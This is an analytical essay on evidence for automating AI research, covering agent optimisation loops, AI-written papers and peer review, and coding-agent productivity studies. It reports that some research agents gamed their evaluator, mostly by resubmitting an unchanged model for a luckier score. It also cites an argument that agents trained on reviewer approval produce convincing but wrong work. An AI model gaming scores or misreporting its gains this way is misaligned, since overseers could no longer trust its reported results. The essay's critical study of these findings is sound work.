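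*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) studied agents that improve through repeated rounds of changes. Single selection steps did no better than chance, most of the recorded gains disappeared on careful re-evaluation, and separate runs drifted further apart with every round. *Phantom Gains* (2026) ran two self-training methods three times each, with different random choices each time. One method raised accuracy by 5.6 to 6.9 points in every run. The other raised it by 4.0 points in the first run but lowered it by 2.8 and 1.0 points in the next two, so the first run alone would have made both methods look worth using.

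Karpathy's score averages over far more text than 16 questions, so it is less noisy than these examples. But the agent uses the same validation text in every experiment, so over hundreds of trials it may find changes that suit that text in particular. *AutoScientists* therefore treats the number as a development score. A proper check requires new text as well as new runs.

### Making training code faster

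Anthropic gives each new Claude model a task similar to Karpathy's. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times by April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

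Luck is less likely to explain this result than the others in this section, because timing noise could not plausibly turn a threefold speed-up into a fiftyfold one. But Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a real-world training speed-up, because it depends on how much waste the starting code contains. A script that people have tuned for years has much less to remove. The comparison with the human is more useful, although Anthropic reports how long the person took but not how long Claude took.

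Anthropic describes Claude as having gone from "super helpful to superhuman" at optimizing steps within a clearly defined experiment. This claim is about implementation, since the task comes with a goal, a way to measure it, and correctness checks that rule out changes that speed up the program by breaking it. A professor could accept the figure of 52 without changing her forecast of when the occupation "AI researcher" will be automated.

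### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a more open task in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship program. The agents looked for training methods that would correct ten kinds of bad behavior in open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The behaviors included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

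Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier methods that other agents had compiled. Each agent then proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received a score from a separate evaluator and posted the result for the other agents to build on.

The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves:

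closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If a model refuses 60% of disguised harmful requests before training and 80% afterwards, training has closed 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.5, of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues measured each failure with three to five benchmarks and combined the scores with a geometric mean. A method that scored 0.8, 0.8 and 0 would get zero overall, so an agent could not score well by improving on one benchmark and ignoring another. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

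For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety supplied 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours, and the study team implemented the ideas and trained each one three times. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

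Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison, for two reasons. The people submitted ideas without seeing how they scored, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upward, as in the overnight example. Luck probably can't explain a gap as wide as 85 against 20, but the lack of revision might explain much of it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the check on general abilities scored above zero, as one might expect of first drafts. The researchers may not have been the strongest available either, and scientists at frontier labs have more time and resources to develop an idea.

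The gains look real, because on all ten failures the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. But some agents did exploit the noise. Chen and colleagues judged 39 of the 1,601 methods to be cheating, and in 26 of those cases the agent had submitted the same model again to get a luckier score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of these attempts became a reported result.

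Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets performed about equally well. For problems like these, a researcher's idea seems to add little once an agent can read the literature and test a method every half hour. But the agents mostly applied known methods, and on sycophancy 98% of their proposals were variants of one published technique.

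This is close to the fine-tuning task in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which the researchers surveyed gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do by 2028. The match is imperfect because the agents in this study had a long briefing, while the survey described the task in one sentence. Still, the researchers' forecast for this kind of work was apparently close to the labs', and if anything slightly late.

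### Transfer, the score and the explanation

Loops like this score changes on a small model, but labs care about large ones. Another Hacker News commenter objected that five minutes of training may reward changes that speed up early learning but hurt later. Karpathy's changes did carry over to a model about twice as deep, and those of Chen and colleagues to models up to 4.7 times larger. In another Anthropic experiment, published in April 2026, agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the performance lost to weak supervision, compared with 23% for two human researchers working for about a week, but their method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Even the largest of these successful transfers is small compared with the step to a frontier model, which may need thousands of times the compute of a test run.

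A person also has to choose the score. Anthropic concluded from the April experiment that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without overfitting. Designing these evaluations is hard. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, from the research organization Arcadia Impact, reports that the metrics often failed to capture the purpose of the task, and that researchers who read the long logs misunderstood what the agents had done. Even in the study of ten failures, the winning methods lowered the models' ability to follow instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed the check because the test was too small to distinguish drops of that size from noise.

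Some research has no usable score, so people have to judge the output. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that agents trained to satisfy these reviewers will mostly make the mistakes the reviewers are least likely to catch. An agent could then produce a lot of convincing but wrong research.

The last omission is the reason a change works. A higher score is measured on one program, and another program built on the same idea may do worse. *The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having agents write new implementations of the ideas behind winning programs on 31 small prediction tasks. The winning programs scored about 0.4 points better on average than the new versions. This difference is small, and removing a single task nearly eliminated it in one of the analyses, so the effect may be limited to a few problems. Still, an agent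 that attributes the whole gain to the idea can waste later experiments on it.

Agents also seem to reproduce gains from engineering more reliably than gains from insight. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 attempted six scientific benchmarks four times each. Gains from better engineering were nearly the same across runs, but a gain that depended on noticing an unusual way to restate the training objective appeared in only two of the four.

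### Why a lab might not mind

A lab can answer that the purpose of the work is a better model. If a new training order lets the company reach the same loss with half the compute, its customers don't need to know why it works. Anthropic argues that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart and that "most progress is incremental" in between, as researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Karpathy expects every frontier lab to run loops like his. He describes a swarm of agents that tunes small models and promotes the most promising ideas to larger and larger ones, with people contributing "on the edges". He admits that this is far more complex at scale but calls it "just engineering".

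The reply is convincing for anything a lab can measure cheaply, but weaker for expensive runs. Knowing why a change works is one of the few ways to predict whether a small gain will hold in a full-size run. Conferences also ask for explanations, along with novelty, but a lab that never published would still want explanations before spending $100 million on a training run.

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a model much closer to a product. Over about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 ways of training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. The best one reached 65% on an alignment audit using only about 2,400 training examples. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%. People chose the ten behaviors and the audit, and the agent could create training data but could not propose new training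 methods.

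## Papers written by AI and how reviewers judged them

An agent like Karpathy's succeeds if it improves a score, but a university group usually needs other researchers to accept its paper. Several teams have shown AI-written papers to human experts, and one paper got passing scores at a 2025 workshop. In the most thorough test so far, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could do all the engineering for two research projects, but experts rejected both resulting papers.

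### What reviewers look for

NeurIPS tells its 2026 reviewers to judge papers on quality, clarity, significance and originality. Quality mostly means soundness, or whether the methods are appropriate and the evidence supports the claims. A clear paper gives an expert enough detail to reproduce the results. A paper is significant if other people are likely to use it or build on it, and original if it offers new insight and differs from earlier work.

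At NeurIPS, a paper can count as original without introducing a new method. New insight into existing methods or a demonstrated gain in efficiency earns equal credit. A new combination of known techniques can also qualify, but reviewers must check that the authors explain the reasoning behind it.

Papers whose main result is that something doesn't work must meet a higher standard. They have to change how researchers approach an important question, and the result has to be surprising. NeurIPS gives the example of a proof that a linear classifier can't separate two groups divided by a curved boundary. The proof could be rigorous, clear and important, but it would surprise few readers.

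Authors mostly justify their work by how well it performs. Abeba Birhane and colleagues studied 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarizes their study in its *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. According to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), they found that performance was the most common value, appearing in 87% of the papers. Generalization, efficiency and novelty were also common, though authors rarely stated them openly. The figure may be lower for the field as a whole, because the most cited papers probably include more useful methods than the average paper does. Still, academics and lab staff both want higher scores, and conferences also want a contribution that other researchers can learn from.

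### How the AI Scientist writes a paper

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built the AI Scientist with researchers at Oxford and the University of British Columbia. The first version started from a working training script that a person had supplied, and its experiments were often short-sighted. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) introduced a version that writes its own code and explores many variants of it. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe both versions in *Nature*. A person gives the newer version a topic, and it then goes through four phases:

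1. **Ideas.** It writes proposals that look like the abstract of a paper, each with a problem, a new method and an expected outcome. It searches the literature and revises or drops ideas that somebody has already published.
2. **Experiments.** It builds a first working experiment, tunes the settings, runs the main experiments and then removes or changes components to see which ones matter. At each of these stages it tries many versions of the code, runs each for up to an hour, and extends the most promising ones.
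3. **Writing.** It turns its results and plots into a conference paper, looks up related work, and has a model that can read images check the figures.
4. **Review.** Another AI system, the Automated Reviewer, writes five reviews based on the NeurIPS guidelines, and a model acting as the senior reviewer combines them into a decision.

The whole process takes from several hours to more than 15 hours. Unlike Karpathy's loop, it includes some ideation, since the system chooses its own hypothesis within the topic. A literature search can show whether an idea is new, but not whether it is worth testing. The first version of the AI Scientist judged that second question by rating its own ideas from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility.

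Lu and colleagues say that the Automated Reviewer performs on par with human reviewers. They checked its verdicts against ICLR's actual decisions, then compared its accuracy with the results of an experiment in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two human committees. Overall accuracy was about the same, but the Automated Reviewer and the human committees made opposite kinds of errors.

| | Second human committee (NeurIPS 2021) | Automated Reviewer (ICLR 2025) |
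|---|---|---|
| Rejected papers that had been accepted | 52% | 17% |
| Accepted papers that had been rejected | 17% | 52% |
| Balanced accuracy (average of the two success rates) | 66% | 66% |

The human committee was stricter than the Automated Reviewer. If ICLR accepts 32 of 100 submissions, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 27 of those and 35 of the other 68, so ICLR would have accepted fewer than half of the papers it passed. Lu and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't exact because the two conferences received different papers.

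The Automated Reviewer's leniency matters because its scores are meant to show that papers by the AI Scientist improve with each generation of models and with more compute. That trend may well be real, since a lenient reviewer can still rank papers correctly. But the claim that recent models produce papers close to workshop standard depends on how strict the reviewer is.

Other AI reviewers are lenient too. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, one accepted 52% of 100 human-written papers that ICLR had rejected and 76% of 100 that ICLR had accepted. It accepted papers written by AI agents less often, with rates of 41% for Claude Code, 13% for OpenAI's Codex and 5% for Kimi Code. *MLReplicate* (2026) used an AI review process to assess 37 papers from several automated systems, including both versions of the AI Scientist. Ten passed, but human experts who then read those ten were markedly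 more critical.

### One paper out of three

To test how human reviewers would judge AI-generated papers, Sakana's team submitted three to an ICLR 2025 workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which collects negative results in deep learning. The organizers agreed to the test in advance and told reviewers that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones.

One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, and ranked in the top 45% of submissions. The organizers said they would very likely have accepted it. Sakana withdrew it, as planned, because the field had not yet decided whether to publish papers written by AI. The other two papers did not meet the bar for acceptance.

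Sakana AI later described the acceptance of one of its three AI-written papers as passing "a rigorous human peer-review process". But the workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%. Three average submissions to the workshop would most likely have produced two acceptances, and would have produced one or none about 22% of the time (3 × 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3³). One acceptance is slightly below average, but three papers are too few to tell whether they were worse than the typical submission. Sakana's own researchers also reviewed the papers and concluded that none was good enough for the main conference.

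People also chose which papers to submit. At each stage they kept the most promising outputs, checking that the idea suited the workshop, that the code ran and did what the idea required, and that the formatting was correct. Lu and colleagues reply that the system would have produced the same three papers without this filtering, though among more papers and at a higher total cost. That is true, but a system that can't reliably check whether its code tests the stated idea needs a supervisor, because such checking is a large part of a supervisor's job.

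The *Nature* paper discusses the system's weaknesses more openly than the earlier announcements did. It lists underdeveloped ideas, incorrect implementations, weak methods and invented citations, and says the system can't consistently meet even a workshop's standard. According to The Point, the journal's peer review led to a longer account of the weaknesses and a more modest claim about automating the whole research process.

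Another company, Intology, reported that its Zochi system had a paper accepted in the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology. Kirgis and colleagues note that people helped with the manuscript, the internal review and the replies to reviewers. The paper met a higher standard than Sakana's, but the human help makes it weaker evidence of what AI can do alone.

### How much a reviewer's verdict is worth

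A rejection may be weak evidence that the research is bad if reviewers often disagree about the same paper. NeurIPS measured this disagreement in 2014 and 2021 by sending some submissions to two committees. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The blog post *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, by arg min, describes the papers ICML accepts as a random subset of its submissions.

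Peer review is a noisy measure, but the NeurIPS results suggest it does contain information. In 2021, two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, and the second accepted 48% of those the first had accepted and 17% of those it had rejected. If both committees had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, the second would have accepted about 25% of each group. Most of the noise probably affects papers near the borderline.

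Noise in peer review makes a single acceptance easy to overrate. Suppose each paper an AI system writes has a 17% chance of acceptance, the same as a paper that one NeurIPS committee has already rejected. If the developer submits ten of them, there is an 84% chance that at least one is accepted (1 − 0.83^10). If the developer reported only the acceptances, the system would seem to have automated the work of a conference author. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by disclosing all three of their submissions and said they had not tried any other venue.

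Conference reviewers are also overloaded. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI text, checked 4,841 accepted papers and found at least 100 invented citations in 51 of them. That is only about 1% of the papers, but each of the 51 had at least three reviewers, and an invented citation is one of the easier errors to check.

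AI also probably generated 21% of the reviews at one 2025 conference, according to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*. At ICML 2026, the organizers randomly assigned some reviewers either to a ban on language models or to a policy that allowed limited help from them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that the choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions. But in an anonymous survey, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model, so the two groups' actual use of models differed less than the policies did. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of a ban than about the effect of AI use on reviews.

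AI reviews seem to track the final decision on a paper less closely than human reviews do. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared the two on 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had at least one review of each kind. A randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average human score than a randomly chosen rejected one about 82% of the time. The figure was 71% for AI scores, and guessing would give 50%. The comparison somewhat favors human reviewers if the decision-makers gave human reviews more weight.

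More reviewers per paper would reduce the noise in reviews but wouldn't settle disagreement about what research is for. If most reviewers think an unexplained improvement isn't a contribution, a larger panel will reject it more consistently.

### Two questions that nobody had answered in public

Kirgis and colleagues, a group led from Princeton, wanted a test more open-ended than a score and more careful than ordinary peer review. They gave an agent the central question from an unpublished paper submitted to NeurIPS 2026, so the agent could not find the answer online. The researchers who wrote the paper, who had spent months on the question, then graded the agent's work as conference reviewers would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

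The test covered two papers. One, which the team calls Personas, examines whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other, TabPFN, is about a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. The paper looks for a way to detect, without knowing the correct answers, when changes in the incoming data have made such a model less accurate.

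Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent framework. Each agent had $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, plus GPU time, its own computer and internet access. It could get criticism from a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, and from three outside AI reviewing tools. The team fixed a software bug, extended the original five-day deadline by one day, and asked the agents to rewrite papers that were too hard to read, but it didn't suggest approaches.

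The agents handled all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing. Before the test, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about likely events expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve, but none did. The experts also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas.

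The papers were still clear rejections.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

In the Personas paper, the agent seemed to have picked its five traits by hand. It trained the model on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, then measured success largely by counting words typical of that trait. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, called this measure potentially circular. He also pointed out that the agent's own results gave little reason to use weights rather than the existing method, which adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs.

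The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent also proposed a simpler detector, which Nguyen considered either identical to one published method or part of another. The detector scored 0.76 on artificial data and 0.60 on real data, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

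Originality was the Personas paper's highest score and tied for the TabPFN paper's highest, so lack of novelty was not the main problem. The TabPFN paper's lowest score was for quality. A company that needed a detector would not care who had published the method first, but it would care that the detector barely beat guessing on real data. These papers would probably have failed by a lab's standard too.

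According to the logs, each agent began with its most ambitious idea, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, dropped it when the test failed, and moved on to a safer idea. The Personas agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Africa wrote that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the experts later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

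Owen's interviewees had expected planning and judgment to remain human work the longest. The agents could produce ideas and run experiments, but they couldn't tell when a small failed test was too weak to justify giving up an idea. A lab scientist needs the same ability to decide whether to follow a disappointing small run with a larger one.

### What two rejections can show

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check that the problem wasn't specific to Opus 4.8 or OpenClaw. This agent spent its whole model budget in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing. It improved on the earlier attempt by finding a real dataset, but its experiments were still too small and it made no new contribution. The team reports no scores from the original authors for this paper, so the judgment is the team's own.

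A reader of *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team's AI as Normal Technology essay about the study, objected that the study measures the framework as much as the model. Better software around the model might fix problems with keeping track of time, remembering instructions and deciding when to stop. The Codex run only partly addresses this objection, because the team spent less effort tuning that setup. The OpenClaw bug also forced the TabPFN agent to restart its session 14 times and the Personas agent five times, with some loss of memory each time, though the Personas paper was not much better despite fewer restarts.

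The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the papers' questions in their own way. In a side comment that he said he would leave out of a real review, Africa complained that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". An outsider might not have minded. Both reviewers are coauthors of the study, and its core team is known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon run out of control. Kirgis and colleagues disclose this and have released the reviews. Some of the failures don't depend on taste. For example, both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

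The study also didn't compare the agents with people given the same task. The original authors worked on their questions for months, and nobody knows how they would have graded a capable doctoral student with six days. Kirgis and colleagues argue that more time would not have helped, because the agents left money unspent and the reviewers objected to the agents' choices rather than to the amount of work. This is plausible for these agents, but a student's paper might well have received a 2 or a 3, which would make the agents' scores look less poor.

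Two projects are too few to show how often agents succeed. Before the experiment, 12 collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance of at least a weak accept. Even if that estimate were exactly right, both papers would be rejected about half the time (0.7²). It is more informative that the agents failed in similar ways in every run, including two earlier trials without extended reasoning. The team plans to test more papers with newer models, including Opus 5.

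The setup is close to both the AI Impacts task of writing a publishable paper from a given question and the way people at labs expect to delegate research, by giving an agent a question and judging its output. The result is therefore evidence against the view that AI can already do either, but it is weak evidence of how long the problems will last. Kirgis and colleagues add that frontier labs may not need this kind of open-ended research if they can make enough progress by improving measurable scores, though they doubt this would be enough for broad self-improvement.

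### A 2% gain in a lab and at a conference

The novelty requirement matters most for positive results. Suppose a doctoral student combines three published tricks for training language models and finds that this lowers excess loss by 2% at every model size tested. The student has repeated the runs with new random seeds, so the gain is real, but can't explain why the combination works.

By the scaling law used earlier, a 2% reduction is equivalent to using about 1.5 times the compute (0.98^(−20) ≈ 1.5), so a training team would adopt the combination if the gain held at larger sizes.

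A NeurIPS reviewer would probably accept that the result is sound, and might call it significant because anyone who trains models could use it. The paper is weaker on originality, because the tricks are known and the student can't give the reasoning that NeurIPS expects for a new combination. One reviewer might accept the paper as a demonstrated gain in efficiency, which the guidelines allow, and another might reject it as a combination of three known ideas. The outcome could easily depend on who reviews it.

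The student could improve the paper's chances by removing one trick at a time to see which ones matter. The AI Scientist already runs such experiments. They would show where the gain comes from but not why it occurs, and a good explanation might require somebody to think of a different experiment. AI could take weeks or years longer to write such papers, depending on how well it learns to design experiments that explain the gain.

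Conferences can also value results that a training team would not. Sakana's paper that passed workshop review reported a method that didn't help, which was the kind of result the workshop's organizers wanted. A training team would have noted the failure and tried something else. In the rejected Personas paper, Africa thought it was significant that a model could pick up the style of a misaligned AI without giving seriously misaligned answers. People who work on AI safety might want to follow that up, but it would not help a training team lower a model's loss.

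## Working with coding agents as evidence

Lab staff who expect AI research to be automated soon often cite how quickly AI has taken over parts of their own work. Many academics now use coding agents too, and could draw the same conclusion from their own experience. But people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them, and much of the gain in coding does not carry over to finished software.

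### METR's trial with early-2025 tools

The clearest measurement of this misjudgment comes from a METR trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The tools it tested are long out of date, so its results don't show how useful agents are now.

METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. Each programmer listed real tasks from their project, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, most chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. Because the programmers had defined each task before the coin flip, longer code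 or work split into smaller pieces couldn't make them look more productive with AI.

The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the programmers knew things about them that nobody had written down. Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing and say their results are consistent with large speed-ups on small new projects.

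The programmers were wrong about AI's average effect on their speed, but they could tell where it would help more. It did not slow them down on the tasks where they had predicted the biggest savings.

Outside experts were even more optimistic. Before seeing the results, 54 machine learning experts from frontier labs and universities predicted that AI would cut the time by 38%, and 34 economists, mostly academics, predicted 39%. Academics could be as optimistic about coding tools as anyone else, at least in 2025.

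### Programmers who won't work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and a larger group of 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In its February 2026 update, METR reports that AI cut the returning programmers' time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new recruits, the cut was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR calls the data an unreliable signal, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI.

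Some programmers declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 5% of the time on eight and 60% on the other two. If the programmer submits only the eight, the experiment measures a saving of 5%, although AI would save 16% across all ten.

METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people. Programmers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken, and one programmer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR thinks that its estimates are probably too low and that AI was saving programmers more time in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

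The refusals are also evidence, because a programmer who would rather turn down paid work than do it without AI clearly values the tool. One compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. But some programmers in the first trial had said that AI made work take less effort, and people may be unwilling to give up a tool that saves effort even if it saves little time.

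### Many more changes, a few more releases

Other researchers have avoided the problem of refusals by counting what programmers produce. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code that a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

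AI was probably not responsible for all of that increase. He and colleagues' main estimate, which compares each developer with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, is 1.46 times. Two stricter methods gave gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They treat their results as an upper bound for other companies because this one was unusually favorable to AI, with no limits on spending.

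A developer's output rose about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing as they used it more, reaching about double after nine months. Productive people may use AI more, so practice may not explain the later growth. If it does, a professor who tries an agent for a weekend will see only a small part of the gain a daily user gets.

The extra changes also doubled each reviewer's load, and the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is mildly reassuring, but that measure misses slower damage such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

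In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the gains through to the release of software to users. They matched more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows how much each measure grew after developers adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them, and agents that work alone.

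| What developers produced | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the stages that people still handle, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage. The elasticity measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. At 0.25, more AI output mostly can't make up for a shortage of human effort, whereas at 1, the value in the earlier model of labor and compute, enough of one input can always make up for a shortage of the other.

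A simplified version with one human stage and equal weights shows how tight this limit is:

output = (½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

X is the amount of AI-assisted work arriving at the stage, H is the human effort there, and both start at 1. The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If X rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even an infinite X would raise it by only 26%. If H then doubles while X stays at 2.8, output reaches about 2.3 times its starting level. If this model is right, forecasts of the speed of AI research should depend more on when AI will take over the human stages than on how much code it writes.

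The human stages have not stopped progress. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, and all the tools together raised them by 30%. But it isn't clear that the extra software is worth much. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four large app marketplaces they studied, but no increase in how much people used new apps. The estimates also leave out software that companies build for their own use, which is most of what a frontier lab writes.

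Anthropic's best-known figure comes from near the top of that table. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. That is a large change in who writes the code. But if a person still writes the same 100 lines as before and an agent adds 400 new ones, AI has written 80% of the code without saving the person any time. If AI had instead taken over 80% of the original work without requiring any human time, output could rise fivefold. The figure is compatible with either case or anything in between.

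The two measures can differ widely. By April 2026, the company that He and colleagues studied labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, yet output per developer had only doubled, and AI probably accounted for only part of that gain. Anthropic may see larger gains, since it has stronger models and staff who know them well, but its 80% figure isn't evidence of that.

Public code gives a much lower figure than Anthropic's 80%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source repositories from 224 organizations that develop AI and found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period it studied. The two figures can't be compared directly, because plenty of AI-written code leaves no trace and the 17% is therefore a minimum.

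### What lab staff and academics use AI for

Academics in general use AI mostly for work other than coding. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, analyzed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academic scientists with free access to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. The count includes messages to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but it probably understates coding, because one message can start an hour of agent work, while a scientist reading a paper may ask ten short questions.

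The scientists came from seven fields, including biology and physics, so their average is a poor guide to machine learning researchers. Data from Anthropic are more useful here. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026), a Chinese press report, describes the company's analysis of 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026. AI and machine learning researchers make up 1.2% of the world's researchers but accounted for 15.2% of the research sessions in Claude Code, almost 13 times their share of researchers. Computer scientists as a whole make up 4.3% of researchers and accounted for 32.7% of the sessions.

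Some of those sessions probably came from companies, and the data cover only one company's product. Even so, the people who write papers for AI conferences, the group AI Impacts surveys, are probably among the heaviest users of coding agents in science. Their experience is likely much closer to a lab engineer's than the OpenAI average suggests.

Labs and academics still differ in how much they can spend on AI and which models they can use. The developers in He and colleagues' study, who had no budget limit, spent an average of $856 on Claude Code in April 2026. OpenAI's median researcher uses more than $600 worth of AI a day, which comes to about $12,000 over 20 working days, or 14 times as much. Few university groups could pay that, though companies subsidize some academics. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* promises free access to its frontier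 models for 100,000 researchers at selected institutions. Lab staff can also use models that their company hasn't released.

The same model could easily speed up a doctoral student more than a lab engineer, because of the code they work in. A student often starts a project from scratch, whereas an engineer may have to work in a million lines of existing code, as METR's first group did. In He and colleagues' data, AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause of the difference.

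Both groups seem to use AI much less for ideas than for code. In the Anthropic data, coming up with ideas and hypotheses made up 4.2% of research sessions in the ordinary Claude products and 2.1% in Claude Code, compared with about 7.1% of researchers' working time. Data analysis made up 48.1% of Claude Code's research sessions and 27.6% of researchers' time.

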